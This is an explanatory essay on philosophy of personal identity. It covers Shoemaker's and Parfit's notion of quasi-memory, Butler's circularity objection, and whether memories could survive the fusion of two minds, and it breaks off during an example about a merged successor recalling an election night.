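# Quasi-memory from two sources and the authority of merged memories

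## What is quasi-memory, and why was it introduced?

Quasi-memory is memory-like knowledge of a past event that comes from someone's experience of the event, though not necessarily the experience of the person who now has the knowledge. Ordinary memory is a special case. Shoemaker (1970) introduced the concept in *Persons and Their Pasts*, and Parfit (1971) took it up in *Personal Identity*. Both were working on the problem of personal identity, which asks what makes a person who exists now the same person as someone who existed earlier. John Locke had looked for the answer in memory, and Shoemaker devised quasi-memory to defend that idea against an objection more than two centuries old.

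### Locke's proposal and Butler's objection

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke defined a person as "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and can consider itself the same thing at different times and places. He held that consciousness makes this possible, so a person's identity extends as far back as their consciousness can reach to past thoughts and actions. If a woman, Anna, remembers dropping a jug of milk on the kitchen floor when she was nine, then for Locke she is the same person as that girl because she can bring the action back with the consciousness she had of it at the time. This holds even if she has a different soul and none of the same matter. Locke wrote that if the mayor of Queinborough shared one consciousness with Socrates, they would be one person. He also wrote that if Socrates awake had no consciousness of what Socrates asleep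 had thought, punishing him for it would be as unjust as punishing a man for what his twin did.

Later writers reduced this to the "memory criterion": a past person is you if and only if you can now remember an experience that person had, or that person could remember one of yours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* sets out the criterion and adds that Locke may never have held it. Whether or not he did, the objection bears on anyone who explains identity by memory.

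In *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736), Butler made two objections to the view that consciousness makes a person the same. The first was that it implies nobody has done anything except what he can remember doing. The second was that consciousness of personal identity "presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute, personal identity", just as knowledge presupposes truth and cannot create it. Anna can remember dropping the jug only if she was the girl who dropped it, so her memory is a way of finding out that she was that girl, not what makes it true. Butler thought that identity needs no definition. A man compares himself now with himself twenty years ago and sees that they are the same, much as he sees that twice two equals four. Butler usually gets the credit for the second objection, although Ayers notes that Leibniz had made nearly the same point before him, and the Stanford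 Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Sergeant and Berkeley as its discoverers.

The circularity in the memory criterion lies in telling a genuine memory from a seeming one. It does not lie in the fact that remembering an action implies having done it, since, as Noonan (1989) points out in *Personal Identity*, a definition of identity has to supply a condition that implies identity. Suppose, contrary to the story so far, that Anna's brother Ben dropped the jug, and that Anna has heard about it so often that she now seems to remember doing it herself. Her impression is vivid and fits what happened. The obvious reason it is not a memory is that Ben dropped the jug and Anna did not, but giving that reason assumes we already know who is who. If only a fact about identity separates real memories from merely seeming ones, we must know whether Anna was the child with the jug before we can know whether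 she remembers, so the criterion cannot help us decide whether she was that child. Noonan doubts that Butler had such a refined objection in mind, but it is the version that Shoemaker set out to answer.

### Remembering an event

The memory at issue is memory of something happening, which philosophers contrast with factual memory, or memory that something was the case. A schoolchild can remember that Caesar invaded Britain, but nobody alive remembers Caesar invading it. Anna remembers that the jug was a wedding present because her mother told her so, but she remembers the jug slipping because she was there. Shoemaker considered an apparent exception. He could say that he remembered Kennedy's assassination, though he did not witness it, but he could hardly say that he remembered Kennedy being shot. He remembered hearing the news and how it affected the people around him, which "the assassination"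 sometimes covers as well.

Event memories differ in their point of view. Anna recalls the handle sliding out of her fingers, so she remembers the accident from the inside, as the person who did it. Ben, who was standing in the doorway, remembers it from the outside, as something he saw his sister do. The same is true of experiences. Someone who remembers a pain from the inside remembers having it, while an onlooker remembers only the wince. People ordinarily remember only their own actions from the inside, so they can use a memory's point of view to tell who did what. A person with quasi-memories couldn't rely on this. She might recall someone else's action from the inside, or her own from the outside, through the eyes of someone who had watched her, and in either case she could be wrong about whose action it was.

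### Shoemaker's two versions

Shoemaker began with what he called the previous awareness condition, that a person remembers an event only if that same person was aware of it when it happened. Few would deny this, but Shoemaker asked why it holds. It may hold merely because we refuse to use the word "remember" in other cases, so that people might have had knowledge just like memory of things that had happened to others, though we wouldn't call it memory. Or it may hold for some deeper reason. To find out, he weakened the condition, so that a person quasi-remembers an event only if someone or other was aware of it at the time. Quasi-memory is otherwise like memory. The knowledge does not rest on inference from diaries, photographs or other present evidence, and the person's present state of mind corresponds to a past "cognitive and sensory state", meaning somebody's awareness of the event as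 it took place.

Shoemaker did not say exactly what this correspondence consists in, but he took it to be fairly fine-grained. Remembering firing a gun requires a different past state from remembering hearing someone else fire one. He also thought that in the actual world all quasi-remembering is remembering, and the concept is a tool for asking what would follow if that were not the case.

His weaker version requires only correspondence, so Anna's recollection is a true quasi-memory if it matches what anyone, at any time or place, experienced in dropping a jug. This makes it nearly worthless as knowledge. There may have been thousands of such accidents, some in kitchens that look just like the one she recalls, and she can't tell from the recollection which kitchen it was, or even whether it was within a thousand miles of her. With ordinary memory, we can exclude a duplicate kitchen on the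 far side of the universe because we know Anna has never been there, but we can't reason this way without the previous awareness condition.

The problem is worse for events that last for some time. Such an event is a series of shorter events, and different parts of a quasi-memory of the whole might match events that had nothing to do with one another. Shoemaker gives the example of a quasi-memory of a stone rolling down a hill. One observer might have seen a stone roll from the top to the middle, and another might have seen a different stone, on a different hill, roll from the middle to the bottom. In Anna's case, the slip could match one child's experience and the crash another's, even if no jug ever fell from hand to floor.

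The stronger version therefore requires that the recollection not only correspond to somebody's past awareness of the event but also exist because of that awareness. Shoemaker, following C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher, thought that ordinary memory already has this causal element. Noonan gives a case that supports them, adapted here from a toothache to a jug. Anna has completely forgotten dropping the jug. A hypnotist who knows nothing of her childhood gives her an impression of dropping one, and by luck it is the same impression she would have had if she had remembered. The impression matches an event in her own past, but she does not remember that event, because she would have had the same impression even if she had never touched a jug.

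Requiring a cause also restores most of the lost knowledge. If causal chains run through space and time without gaps, anyone who could trace the chain back from Anna's recollection would reach a particular kitchen on a particular day. Shoemaker noted that this depends on the assumption that there are no gaps. If causes could act across gaps of any size, the claim that someone's experience caused the recollection would be no more informative than the claim that it matches someone's experience.

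### M-type causal chains

The experience must cause the memory in the right way. Suppose that Ben was at school that day and Anna told him about the jug in the evening. She later forgets it entirely, and at forty she hears the story back from Ben. Her present knowledge comes from her own experience, because she told Ben, who remembered what she said and repeated it. Her knowledge also varies with the facts as it should, since if she had dropped a plate, Ben would now be telling her about a plate. This would satisfy a bare causal requirement, but nobody would say that Anna remembers dropping the jug, because she has only been told about it.

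Shoemaker excludes the case by requiring an "M-type" causal chain, one that resembles the chains that produce actual remembering as closely as it can while still being able, in principle, to run from one person's experience to another person's recollection. Ben's story fails this requirement because the chain passes through testimony. Anna's own record of the accident has gone, and what she has now is Ben's report. The fact that the chain leaves Anna's head and comes back is not enough to disqualify it, since quasi-memory is supposed to allow for chains between people. A chain that passes through testimony would still be the wrong sort if the result felt like remembering. Noonan imagines a hypnotist who drew out a detailed account of someone's early life years ago and now uses it to induce a vivid recollection in the same person, who has since forgotten both that early life and the sessions.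 The recollection is accurate, and the person did have the experience, which is among the recollection's causes, but the chain is still of the wrong sort.

Shoemaker offered no general account of the right sort. He thought it easier to judge particular cases than to state the rule. Much of the later criticism starts from this omission.

He then used M-type chains to link whole minds at different times. A person's total mental state consists of all the memories, quasi-memories and other mental states the person has at a given time. Two total mental states are *directly M-connected* if the later one contains a quasi-memory that an M-type chain links to a corresponding experience in the earlier one. They are *M-connected* if they are directly M-connected, or if each is M-connected with some third total mental state. This definition is recursive, so connections can pass through any number of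 intermediate states.

This solves an old problem about forgetting. At forty Anna remembers the jug, and at eighty she remembers being forty but has forgotten the jug. The plain memory criterion implies that the girl is the same person as the woman of forty, and that the woman of forty is the same person as the woman of eighty, but that the girl and the woman of eighty are different people, which is impossible. M-connection avoids this because the state of the woman of forty connects the other two.

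The definition also allows simultaneous mental states to be M-connected. If a chain of this kind divided, so that two people both had quasi-memories of the girl's accident, their simultaneous total mental states would be M-connected through hers. Two chains that joined in one mind would also connect simultaneous states. Shoemaker calls both "branching", and he presumed that neither happens in the actual world. Where there is no branching, he held, M-connected states all belong to one person, and quasi-remembering amounts to remembering.

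### Parfit's definition

Parfit says in a footnote that he is following Shoemaker, whose paper was still in the press when he wrote. His own version, which he called "q-memory", is more compact. I q-remember an experience, he proposed, if

1. I believe something about an experience in the past, and the belief "seems in itself like a memory belief";
2. somebody, whether or not it was me, really had an experience of that kind;
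3. my belief depends on that experience in the same way, "whatever that is", in which a memory depends on the experience it is a memory of.

Parfit's requirement that someone had the experience is Shoemaker's weakened awareness condition, and his requirement of dependence plays the same role as the M-type chain. Parfit says no more than Shoemaker about what the right kind of dependence is. He defines it by reference to ordinary memory and leaves the details for others to discover. In Anna's case, his definition gives the same results as Shoemaker's stronger version. Her recollection of the handle slipping counts as a quasi-memory. What the lucky hypnotist produced does not count, because it does not depend on her experience at all, and what Ben told her does not count, because it depends on the experience in the wrong way.

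Parfit's account still differs from Shoemaker's in three ways. Parfit has no match-only version. He defines q-memory only for experiences, while Shoemaker also includes events and actions. And he treats q-memory as a kind of belief, while Shoemaker refuses to say what the present state of mind consists in.

Parfit also saw that his opening condition, that q-memories seem like memories, might reintroduce personal identity. If they do seem like memories, then my apparent memory of having an experience is surely an apparent memory of *my* having it. He replied that this objection confuses what people seem to remember with what they assume about it. Anna does seem to remember dropping the jug, from the inside. But her apparent memory of the accident cannot include the fact that she, the person now remembering, is the person who dropped it. She assumes this automatically, and she is entitled to,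 because people do not in fact have q-memories of other people's experiences. If they did, she would have to ask whose experience it was.

Shoemaker and Parfit wanted the concept for different purposes. Shoemaker was defending Locke's view that persons have special access to their own pasts and that memory helps make them who they are. Parfit wanted to show that the relations that matter to us in survival, including memory, can be described without the language of identity. He observed that every memory is also a q-memory, so we could give up the narrower concept of memory without losing anything.

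### Strong and weak remembering

Shoemaker stated his answer to Butler by distinguishing a strong and a weak sense of "remember". Strong remembering requires that the past experience was one's own. Weak remembering is the causal version of quasi-remembering, which requires an M-type chain from an experience that could be anyone's. Since people strongly remember everything they weakly remember, we can't tell from ordinary talk which sense we mean, and Shoemaker suspected that the question may have no answer.

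The distinction lets him take the steps in an order that Butler's objection seemed to forbid. For Anna they go as follows.

1. Anna has a recollection, from the inside, of dropping a jug, and it corresponds to the experience of a certain girl.
2. An M-type chain leads from the girl's experience to Anna's recollection.
3. So Anna weakly remembers dropping the jug.
4. The chain has not branched between that day and this.
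5. So Anna is the girl who dropped the jug, and she strongly remembers dropping it.

The argument works only if the steps before the last don't assume the conclusion. Weak remembering seems to meet this condition, since Anna would still weakly remember the accident if she were one of two people into whom the girl had later divided. To show that the causal chain meets it too, Shoemaker imagines surgeons moving Brown's brain into Robinson's body, and calls the person who wakes up "Brownson". We know enough about the brain's role in memory to say, before deciding who Brownson is, that if Brown's life had gone differently, Brownson's recollections would have differed to match. Shoemaker also resisted philosophers who wanted to explain memory as the *retention* of knowledge and leave causes out, because saying that Brownson has retained what Brown knew already assumes that he is Brown.

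The non-branching requirement is needed because identity is one-to-one. Bernard Williams had objected that several people's memory claims could fit the same past life, so fitting a past life could never amount to identity. Weak remembering has the same problem, because several people could weakly remember one girl's accident. Requiring that the chain of weak remembering never branch solves this by excluding rivals. Parfit gave a similar formula for psychological continuity, which covers intentions and character as well as memory. On his formula, two people at different times are the same person if they are psychologically continuous and no contemporary of either is psychologically continuous with the other. Checking for rivals means counting how many people there are at one time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that as a separate question from what makes a person persist through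 time, so the check does not make the account circular.

Butler's comparison with knowledge then still holds. Strong remembering presupposes identity, as knowledge presupposes truth, so defining identity by strong remembering would be like defining "red" as whatever someone knows to be red. Shoemaker instead uses weak remembering to define identity, and only then explains strong remembering. His condition is also sufficient for identity but not necessary, so Butler's complaint about forgotten actions does not apply. Anna can forget dropping the jug and still be the person who dropped it. But this also means that the condition is not a complete account of identity. It does not settle cases where there are no memories to connect, and defenders of a psychological account have since turned to causal links between mental states of every kind.

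Noonan argues that the circularity has only moved to the notion of an M-type chain. To decide whether a chain is M-type, he says, we have to ask what would stop us from saying that the later person is the earlier one if no rival existed, and that question already uses the concept of identity. He imagines a world in which children sometimes recall, from the inside, things that happened to their mothers before the children were born. A woman there dies giving birth to her only child, a daughter who recalls dropping a jug that her mother dropped. Since nothing has branched, Shoemaker must say either that the daughter is her mother or that the chain between them is not M-type. Noonan finds no reason to deny that it is M-type except a prior conviction that they are two people.

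Shoemaker could answer that recollections passed on before birth are transmitted by a process very different from the one by which a brain retains its own experiences, and that physiologists could establish this without relying on judgments about personal identity. That seems right for Brownson, where the whole brain moves. It is less convincing for Noonan's world, because "as much like actual remembering as possible" doesn't specify how different a chain can be and still count. Noonan, though, objects to defining identity by M-type chains. He accepts a looser notion of quasi-memory, a capacity for direct knowledge of the past that isn't limited to one's own past, and he thinks it can be part of a broader psychological account of personal identity without making that account circular.

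## How can one successor inherit two streams of experience?

Shoemaker and Parfit both described minds that have quasi-memories from two streams of experience. A stream is one subject's continuous experience up to the merger, and the successor is the single subject who exists afterwards and recalls both streams. The streams may share a source, as when one mind divides and reunites, or come from two strangers. The successor may recall a whole life from one stream and only a few scenes from the other.

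### A mind that divides and reunites

In *Personal Identity*, Parfit imagined that he could disconnect the two hemispheres of his brain at will. Near the end of a maths exam, he sees two ways to approach the last problem. He disconnects the hemispheres, works on one calculation with each hand, then reconnects them and writes a fair copy of the better result. Parfit (1984) retold the story in more detail in *Reasons and Persons*, where he is taking a physics exam with fifteen minutes left. His hemispheres are exactly alike, and he divides his mind for ten minutes by raising an eyebrow.

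He does not feel the division. In each stream, his experience seems to continue from what came before, except that he has lost half his visual field and can no longer feel or move one of his arms. In the stream that controls his right hand, he remembers choosing that hand for the longer calculation, and he begins it. He can see his left hand writing, so he knows that he is also working on the other calculation, but he is not aware of thinking it through. He can look to see how it is going, as he might look at the paper on the next desk. Then he lowers an eyebrow, and he suddenly seems to remember having just worked on two calculations, each without any awareness of working on the other.

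Parfit argued that these apparent memories would be accurate. His two hands visibly wrote out two calculations, and he later recalls two matching series of thoughts. It would be very implausible to say that he did either calculation unconsciously. Part of this story has happened to real people, whose hemispheres surgeons disconnected to treat epilepsy. If the word "hat" appears on the left of such a patient's view, his left hand can pick out a hat from hidden objects while he insists that he saw nothing. These patients are evidence that a mind can divide, but their division is permanent, so they leave open whether one mind could later recall both streams. Parfit relies on our ability to imagine that reunion.

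Parfit found it hard to believe that the exam involved more than one person. Suppose he ceased to exist when his mind divided, and two new people each did a calculation. They would live for ten minutes, each wrongly believing that he was Parfit, and the man who handed in the paper would be wrong to think he had had their thoughts. It is no easier to believe that Parfit did one calculation and somebody else did the other. In each stream he might suspect that someone else was doing the other calculation, but after the reunion he would remember both suspicions and have no reason to think that only one was right. In his earlier paper, Parfit had pointed out that the mind soon reunited and that there was only one body. If the halves had stayed apart and developed differently, he wrote, there would have been less and less point in speaking of one person.

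If one person has both streams, the experiences in each stream cannot be unified simply by being his, because those in the other stream are his too. Parfit's answer is that a single state of awareness unites the experiences in a stream at any moment. While the person writes with his right hand, he is aware all at once of a step in the calculation, cramp in his fingers and a neighbour's squeaking pen. No state of awareness includes both these experiences and those in the other stream. After the reunion, he can recall both calculations and compare them, which he could not do while his mind was divided, even though he was never aware of doing both at once.

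### Two strangers and a blood transfusion

Shoemaker imagined two people, Brown and Smith, who coalesce into one. This is fusion, the reverse of fission, in which one subject divides into two. The successor quasi-remembers from the inside what both Brown and Smith did. Shoemaker saw serious objections to identifying the successor with either man, but he thought it clear that if anyone now alive is either of them, it is the successor, since there is no other candidate.

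His other case is deliberately fanciful. Suppose that memories were stored chemically in the blood rather than in brain cells, so that someone who received a transfusion sometimes acquired quasi-memories of a few of the donor's actions. A man wakes up in hospital after a transfusion and recalls, from the inside, repairing a bicycle that he never touched. We would not conclude that he had become a different person, or deny that the donor repaired the bicycle just because someone else now recalls repairing it. The donor is still alive and also recalls the repair from the inside.

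Shoemaker compared the two cases to rivers. The case of Brown and Smith is like two forks of equal width joining to make one river, and the transfusion case is like a river taking in several small tributaries. The water represents M-type causal chains, and a point downstream represents the mind of the person who now has the recollections.

The rivers differ in whether anything makes one branch the main one. If we take away the bicycle and everything else that came with the transfusion, the history of one person, the patient, remains. If we take away what came from Brown, Smith's history remains, but we could equally well have taken away what came from Smith. Other cases fall between these extremes, with unequal but substantial contributions from both sources. A transfusion might bring a tenth of a donor's recollections, or half of them. Shoemaker required a person's own memories to outnumber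 those from any one tributary, because otherwise the tributary would be the main stream.

Parfit had also compared the mind to a river. A canal keeps to a single channel, but a river can split around an island and join up again, and he thought the history of one person's mind could do the same. In the exam, the two streams come from the same source, whereas Brown's and Smith's streams come from different sources.

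In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined people who fuse every autumn and divide every spring, so that each of them lives for only half a year. Their histories mix so thoroughly that, for some pairs of dates, everyone who lived before the earlier date is psychologically continuous with everyone who will live after the later one. For these people, the word "I" would cover too short a time for most of the ways we use it, so they would have to talk about past and future selves instead. They would also inherit more than two streams of experience, since two people who fused in autumn might each have quasi-memories from people who fused the year before.

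### What fusion keeps and what it loses

In Parfit's version of fusion, two people's bodies grow into one while they are unconscious, and one person wakes up. This person can quasi-remember living both lives, and Parfit held that none of the quasi-memories need be lost. But any two people have different characters, desires and intentions, and the person who wakes up cannot keep all of them.

Some of these features are compatible. Parfit supposes that he likes the architect Palladio and intends to visit Venice, and that he is about to fuse with someone who likes the painter Giotto and intends to visit Padua. The successor will have both tastes and both intentions, and since the cities are close together, he can easily carry out both. But if Parfit hates red hair and always votes Labour, and the other person loves red hair and always votes Conservative, the successor will be indifferent to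 red hair and won't vote reliably for either party. Parfit suggests that incompatible features of equal strength cancel out, and that when one is stronger, it survives in a weaker form. In *Reasons and Persons* he added that the results might be as predictable as those of dominant and recessive genes. His example there is a "tone-deaf floating voter", the successor of one person who loves Wagner and always votes for a Socialist and another who hates Wagner and always votes for a Conservative.

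Parfit doesn't explain why recollections can be added together when desires cannot, but the reason seems to be that each recollection is about a particular past event. One of the originals was moved to tears at a Wagner opera, and the other walked out of one on a different evening. Both events happened, and recalling one doesn't prevent anybody from recalling the other. The successor can even recall both loving and hating Wagner. But he can't love and hate Wagner now in the way the two originals did, because his tastes have to guide a single person's choices. He has one vote in each election and can be in only one place at a time. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), nobody can be both an optimist and a pessimist, or intend both to go shopping and not to go.

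A successor can inherit recollections of two events that happened at the same hour in different cities. These conflict only if the successor assumes that one person was present at both events, and quasi-memories don't require that assumption. Recollections of a single event can conflict more seriously, because if two witnesses recall incompatible things about it, at least one of them must be wrong. The successor can still inherit both recollections and try to work out afterwards which to believe, so keeping every recollection doesn't guarantee a consistent account of the past.

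The limit on desires is also less strict than Parfit's examples suggest. A smoker may want for years both to smoke and to give up, without the two desires cancelling out, and a successor might likewise be torn about Wagner instead of indifferent to him. Intentions leave less room for conflict, since nobody can spend all of Monday in both Venice and Padua. Parfit only suggests that opposing desires might cancel out, and his contrast with memory does not depend on it, because a successor still could not act on both desires but could recall two different evenings without conflict. Whether a recollection of loving Wagner would stay the same in someone who no longer cared for his music is a further question.

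Parfit thought that fusion could be worse than ordinary survival even if the successor kept all the quasi-memories. In *Reasons and Persons*, he holds that the value to a person of his relation to a successor depends on how closely the two are connected and on what he thinks of the successor's features. If only the struggle for Socialism and what he finds in Wagner gave Parfit's life meaning, fusion with a Wagner-hating Conservative might be nearly as bad as death, even if the successor could recall every opera and every election. Losing memories can also be welcome. Parfit imagines that hypnosis rids him of his untidiness, laziness, fear of flying, nicotine addiction and all his memories of a wretched life, and he judges that removing these would more than make up for the weaker connection.

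The philosopher Grant Gillett objected that some of these examples, especially fusion, are hard even to imagine. Parfit, in *A Response*, agreed that fusion "raises many doubts", and said that this was why he had discussed it only briefly. He claimed that no quasi-memories need be lost, but he did not explain how two brains with different histories could grow into one while keeping every recollection from both. The exam is easier to imagine, because the halves belong to one brain and have been apart for only ten minutes.

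### Nora

Suppose that on Monday a machine duplicates a woman called Nora. There are now two women, each with Nora's character and her recollections of everything up to that day. One goes to work in Lisbon and the other in Oslo.

On Wednesday they both join a video call in which the chair announces a decision about the budget. During the call Lisbon Nora insults Oslo Nora. Afterwards Lisbon Nora recalls that the chair approved the budget, and Oslo Nora recalls that the chair rejected it. At noon on Thursday one of them is at a concert and the other is swimming. On Friday they merge, and the one woman who wakes up has quasi-memories from both streams.

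Brown and Smith share no past and may never have met, so whatever their successor recalls from before the fusion comes from one man's life or the other's. The merged Nora's recollections of school come from a single childhood, though they reached her by two routes, through Lisbon and through Oslo. Her two streams differ only in what happened between Monday and Friday. Far fewer differences have to cancel out in her case, since two women who have been apart for four days will still share most of their tastes and plans, while Brown and Smith may have spent decades becoming different people.

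Nora's mind divides and then reunites, as the mind in the exam does, but while divided she lives in two bodies in two cities. The two Noras can also talk to each other, so both streams include the insult. Lisbon Nora experiences saying it, and Oslo Nora experiences hearing it.

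## Would a memory stay the same memory in a merged mind?

Parfit claimed that fusion need not destroy any quasi-memories, even though it changes what the successor wants and admires. This assumes that a recollection can stay the same when the rest of the mind changes. Holists about memory deny this because they think what a recollection represents depends partly on the person's other memories, beliefs and attachments. On their view, a recollection loses some of its content when it moves into a different mind, so the successor of two people inherits altered versions of what each remembered.

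### Jane's memories of Venice

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines surgeons who can copy memory-traces, the changes in brain cells that store long-term memories, from one brain into another. Jane agrees to receive copies of some of Paul's. When she wakes up, she seems to remember crossing the marble paving of a square while pigeons flapped and gulls cried, and looking over green water at a white church against a thundercloud. She recognizes the church from photographs as San Giorgio, in Venice, but she knows that she has never been to Italy and that Paul often goes there.

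One of Jane's recollections is unusual enough to check. She seems to remember lightning that forked and struck both the church's bell tower and the red funnel of a passing tugboat. She asks Paul, who remembers it too and has kept the newspaper that reported it. Parfit concluded that Jane should not dismiss her apparent memory as a delusion, because she has an accurate quasi-memory of how the lightning looked to Paul and knows part of what it was like to be him that day.

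Parfit thought that even if Jane seems to remember a child running towards *her*, she can conclude that the child ran towards Paul. Sometimes she could easily tell whose experience she was recalling, as when she remembers shaving a beard and seeing Paul's face in the mirror. At other times she might never find out, as with a tune that one of them once heard. Recalling a few scenes from Venice would not make her Paul, because Parfit's account of a single life requires overlapping chains of quasi-memory and at least half as many direct connections each day as most actual lives contain.

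### Schechtman's dilemma

Venice is a convenient example for Parfit because almost any tourist could have had the experience. The scene is mostly light, water and noise, and Jane already knows the church. In *Personhood and Personal Identity* (1990), Marya Schechtman considered a more personal memory, described by the philosopher Edward Casey, of going to see the film *Small Change* with his family. Casey remembers being there with his wife and his children, rather than merely picturing a woman and some children in a cinema.

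Suppose the surgeons copy this memory into Jane's brain. If the images arrive without the recognition, Jane pictures some strangers in the dark and has no idea why she is sitting with them. If the recognition arrives too, she seems to remember an outing with a wife and children she has never had, which looks like a delusion. So the transplanted memory either loses its meaning as an evening with the family or misleads Jane. And if it is this memory partly because these are *my* children, Parfit cannot use it to explain personal identity without assuming identity at the start.

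Parfit could reply that Jane need not be deluded. A stick in water looks bent even to people who know it is straight, and Jane could likewise have the impression that the woman is her wife while knowing that she is Casey's wife. But it is hard to see how a single memory could give Jane that impression. Casey recognises his wife because he has years of other memories of her, and the surgeons might have to copy many of those too. Once they had copied enough for Jane to recognise everyone in the cinema, they would no longer be adding one isolated memory to her mind.

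Bernecker (2011), in *Further thoughts on memory*, calls Schechtman's view "constitutive holism" and describes what she calls an engineering version of the argument. If the brain stores memories by adjusting the strengths of many connections between cells, and the same connections store many memories, surgeons may be unable to copy just a few memories. Parfit had already accepted that a memory-trace probably involves many cells, but he supposed that surgeons could copy it anyway.

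Roache's *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity* reports another objection, from David Wiggins, John McDowell and Quassim Cassam, that Parfit's notion of quasi-memory depends on the notion of memory and so cannot replace it. We explain Jane's condition by saying that she seems to remember something, then removing the assumption that it happened to her. Nobody who lacked the idea of memory could follow this explanation. Jane also needs to know more than Paul, who simply remembers the lightning. As Parfit admits, she learns about Paul's experience only if she knows roughly what caused her recollection. McDowell thinks that accounts like Parfit's therefore still face Butler's charge of circularity. Buford (2009), in *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory*, rejects this conclusion by distinguishing two ways first-person judgements can be protected from error.

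Learning about memory first does not prove that quasi-memory is the less basic notion. Children learn whole numbers before fractions, but whole numbers are a special case of the numbers that fractions can express. Jane's need for background knowledge is harder to dismiss, because it affects how she knows about Venice and not just how we describe her. In *A Defence of Quasi-Memory* (2006), Roache accepted the objection to quasi-memory as Parfit introduced it, but argued that a weaker notion is enough for Parfit's main conclusion, that identity is not what matters in survival. The weaker notion may also be enough for a successor who only wants to know what happened in two past lives.

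### Content from outside the mind

Bernecker rejects holism in favour of content externalism, the view that what a mental state is about depends on the person's relations to their physical and social surroundings. On this view, Paul's memory is about San Giorgio because he was looking at it, and a copy in Jane's brain can be about San Giorgio even though her other memories are quite different.

Another of Parfit's examples is a harder test, although he used it to describe what evidence for reincarnation would be like. A Japanese woman seems to remember living as a Celtic warrior in the Bronze Age. She recalls burying a bracelet shaped like two fighting dragons beside a particular megalith, just before she was killed in battle. Archaeologists dig there and find the bracelet in earth that nobody has disturbed for at least two thousand years. Her mind is very different from the warrior's, and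 she may not know whether he wore the bracelet for luck or had promised it to a god, but she knows what it looks like and where he buried it.

Schechtman can accept all this and still say that something is missing. Externalism may explain how Jane's image of a woman in a cinema could be an image of Casey's wife, but Jane would still see a stranger. A recollection can therefore still be about the same thing after losing much of what its original owner understood by it.

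Bernecker also appeals to amnesia. If every memory took its content from the memories around it, a person who lost many memories should find that the rest had changed too, but this doesn't seem to happen. In *Memory and identity* (2011), Schechtman replies that Bernecker has shown only that some memories do not presuppose identity. She thinks the memories people use to explain personal identity, their autobiographical memories of their own experiences, do presuppose it.

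Bernecker answered with the case of R.B., whom Klein and Nichols studied in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*. After a car hit him in his forties, R.B. could still recall scenes from his past, but he did not feel that they were his. He could clearly picture being on a beach in New London with his family as a child, but it felt like looking at a photo of someone else's holiday. "I did not own any memories that came before my injury," he said. Over about eight months he came to own them again, at first one at a time. Bernecker takes this to suggest that even autobiographical memories need not present the past as one's own.

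Roache thinks Klein and Nichols misread the case. R.B. also said that recalling an evening with friends in a study lounge at MIT had "the feeling of imagining", as if his parents had described it from their own college days. On her reading, his experiences did not feel like memories at all, so he is not an example of someone whose memories lacked only the sense of ownership. She adds that a period of abnormal memory in a man who had remembered normally for forty-three years does not show that memory could always work like that. Memory gives us knowledge of the past without inference only if we can usually tell that we are remembering.

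Roache's reading seems to fit what R.B. said better. Even on that reading, R.B. could describe the beach and the study lounge while they felt foreign to him, so the details of a scene can remain available when a person's feeling about them changes. But his other memories and beliefs stayed with him. He said he had never doubted that the evening at MIT was part of his life, perhaps because his memories formed a continuous pattern leading up to the present. His case therefore can't show whether a memory would survive a move into somebody else's mind.

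Marc Slors looked for an alternative to quasi-memory and, as Garavaso explains in *Psychological Continuity*, added narrativity and embodiment to Parfit's account of psychological continuity. On this approach, whether a series of mental states belongs to one person depends partly on how they fit together in the story of an embodied life. Paul's view of San Giorgio belongs with his walk across the square and the boat he took afterwards, but it has no such place in Jane's life. Roache lists Slors among those who think memory is evidence of identity but not what identity consists in.

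Each of Nora's two streams would pass his test on its own, since the walk to the concert hall leads to the concert and the walk to the pool leads to the swim. The streams don't combine into a single story of one body moving around on Thursday, but the merged Nora can follow both of them up to Friday. Jane can't do that with her few scenes from Paul's life.

### Moving a whole mind

If a memory depends on the memories around it, the obvious remedy is to move them all together. Parfit describes a machine that scans him on Earth and builds a replica of him on Mars without destroying the original. Just before pressing the button, Parfit thinks that snow is falling. A few minutes later the replica wakes up, seems to remember just having had that thought, and concludes that it must be cold. The replica believes he had both thoughts, but Parfit had the first. The thought about snow has still kept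 enough of its content for the replica to draw the sensible conclusion from it.

Some critics hold that even when a whole psychology carries over, the people who exist after a division do not have genuine quasi-memories. Schechtman raised a related problem for Bernecker using his own theory, which requires memories to be accurate. Some memories refer to the person who has them, as when I remember being frightened or remember a dog running towards me. If somebody else inherits such a memory through fission, the memory is wrong about whose past it was. Bernecker agreed that these memories would not count as quasi-memories, which leaves only memories about the outside world that do not refer to the person remembering.

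This is a large concession because it excludes most memories of what people did and felt, which are the ones a successor would most want to keep. But it depends on treating "this happened to me" as part of the memory, whereas Parfit took it to be a separable belief. If the replica learns about the machine, he can give up the belief that he had the first thought and still recall the thought about snow. On Parfit's view, he then has an accurate quasi-memory of it.

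A merged mind would inherit whole networks of memories. If Casey and Jane fused, the successor would inherit Casey's memories of his marriage as well as of his evening at the cinema, and would recognise the woman in the next seat. The cinema memory could therefore keep the meaning it would lose if surgeons copied it alone. The other half of Schechtman's dilemma remains, because the successor may think of the woman as "my wife", and whether that is a mistake depends on who the successor is.

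The engineering problem also remains, but now it is to store memories of both Casey's life and Jane's in one brain, rather than to separate his evening at the cinema from the rest of his memories. If both sets of memories use the same connections, the adjustments that preserve one set could disturb the other. The problem would be much smaller for the two Noras.

Nora's case also shows how a memory might change when the person's attitudes hardly do. Suppose Lisbon Nora thought her insult was funny. After the merger, Nora recalls both making the joke and how much it hurt to hear it, and she may now wince whenever she thinks of it. A strict holist would say the memory of making the joke has changed. But the same thing happens to anyone who later learns that their joke hurt someone, and we don't usually conclude that they have stopped remembering it.

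The merged Nora can also recall that she meant no harm at the time. As in Parfit's exam, a person can remember what it was like not to know something they now know. So a memory can stay accurate without the mind that has it returning to its earlier state.

### An election victory

Suppose Ruth, who has always supported Labour, once stood for a council seat that the Conservatives had held for thirty years. After midnight, in a school gym, an official announced that she had won by 41 votes. Her campaign manager burst into tears. Ruth has been proud of that night ever since. She now fuses with Miles, who has always voted Conservative and has never heard of this election. Their political loyalties cancel out, and the person who wakes up, Sam, supports neither party.

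Sam can still remember what happened, including the gym, the figures and the majority of 41, none of which depends on which party he would vote for. He understands what the figures mean because Ruth and Miles both knew how elections work. He can also recall how the evening looked and felt, including Ruth's tired legs, the manager's face and the rush of pride. He has felt proud on other occasions, so he knows what sort of feeling it was.

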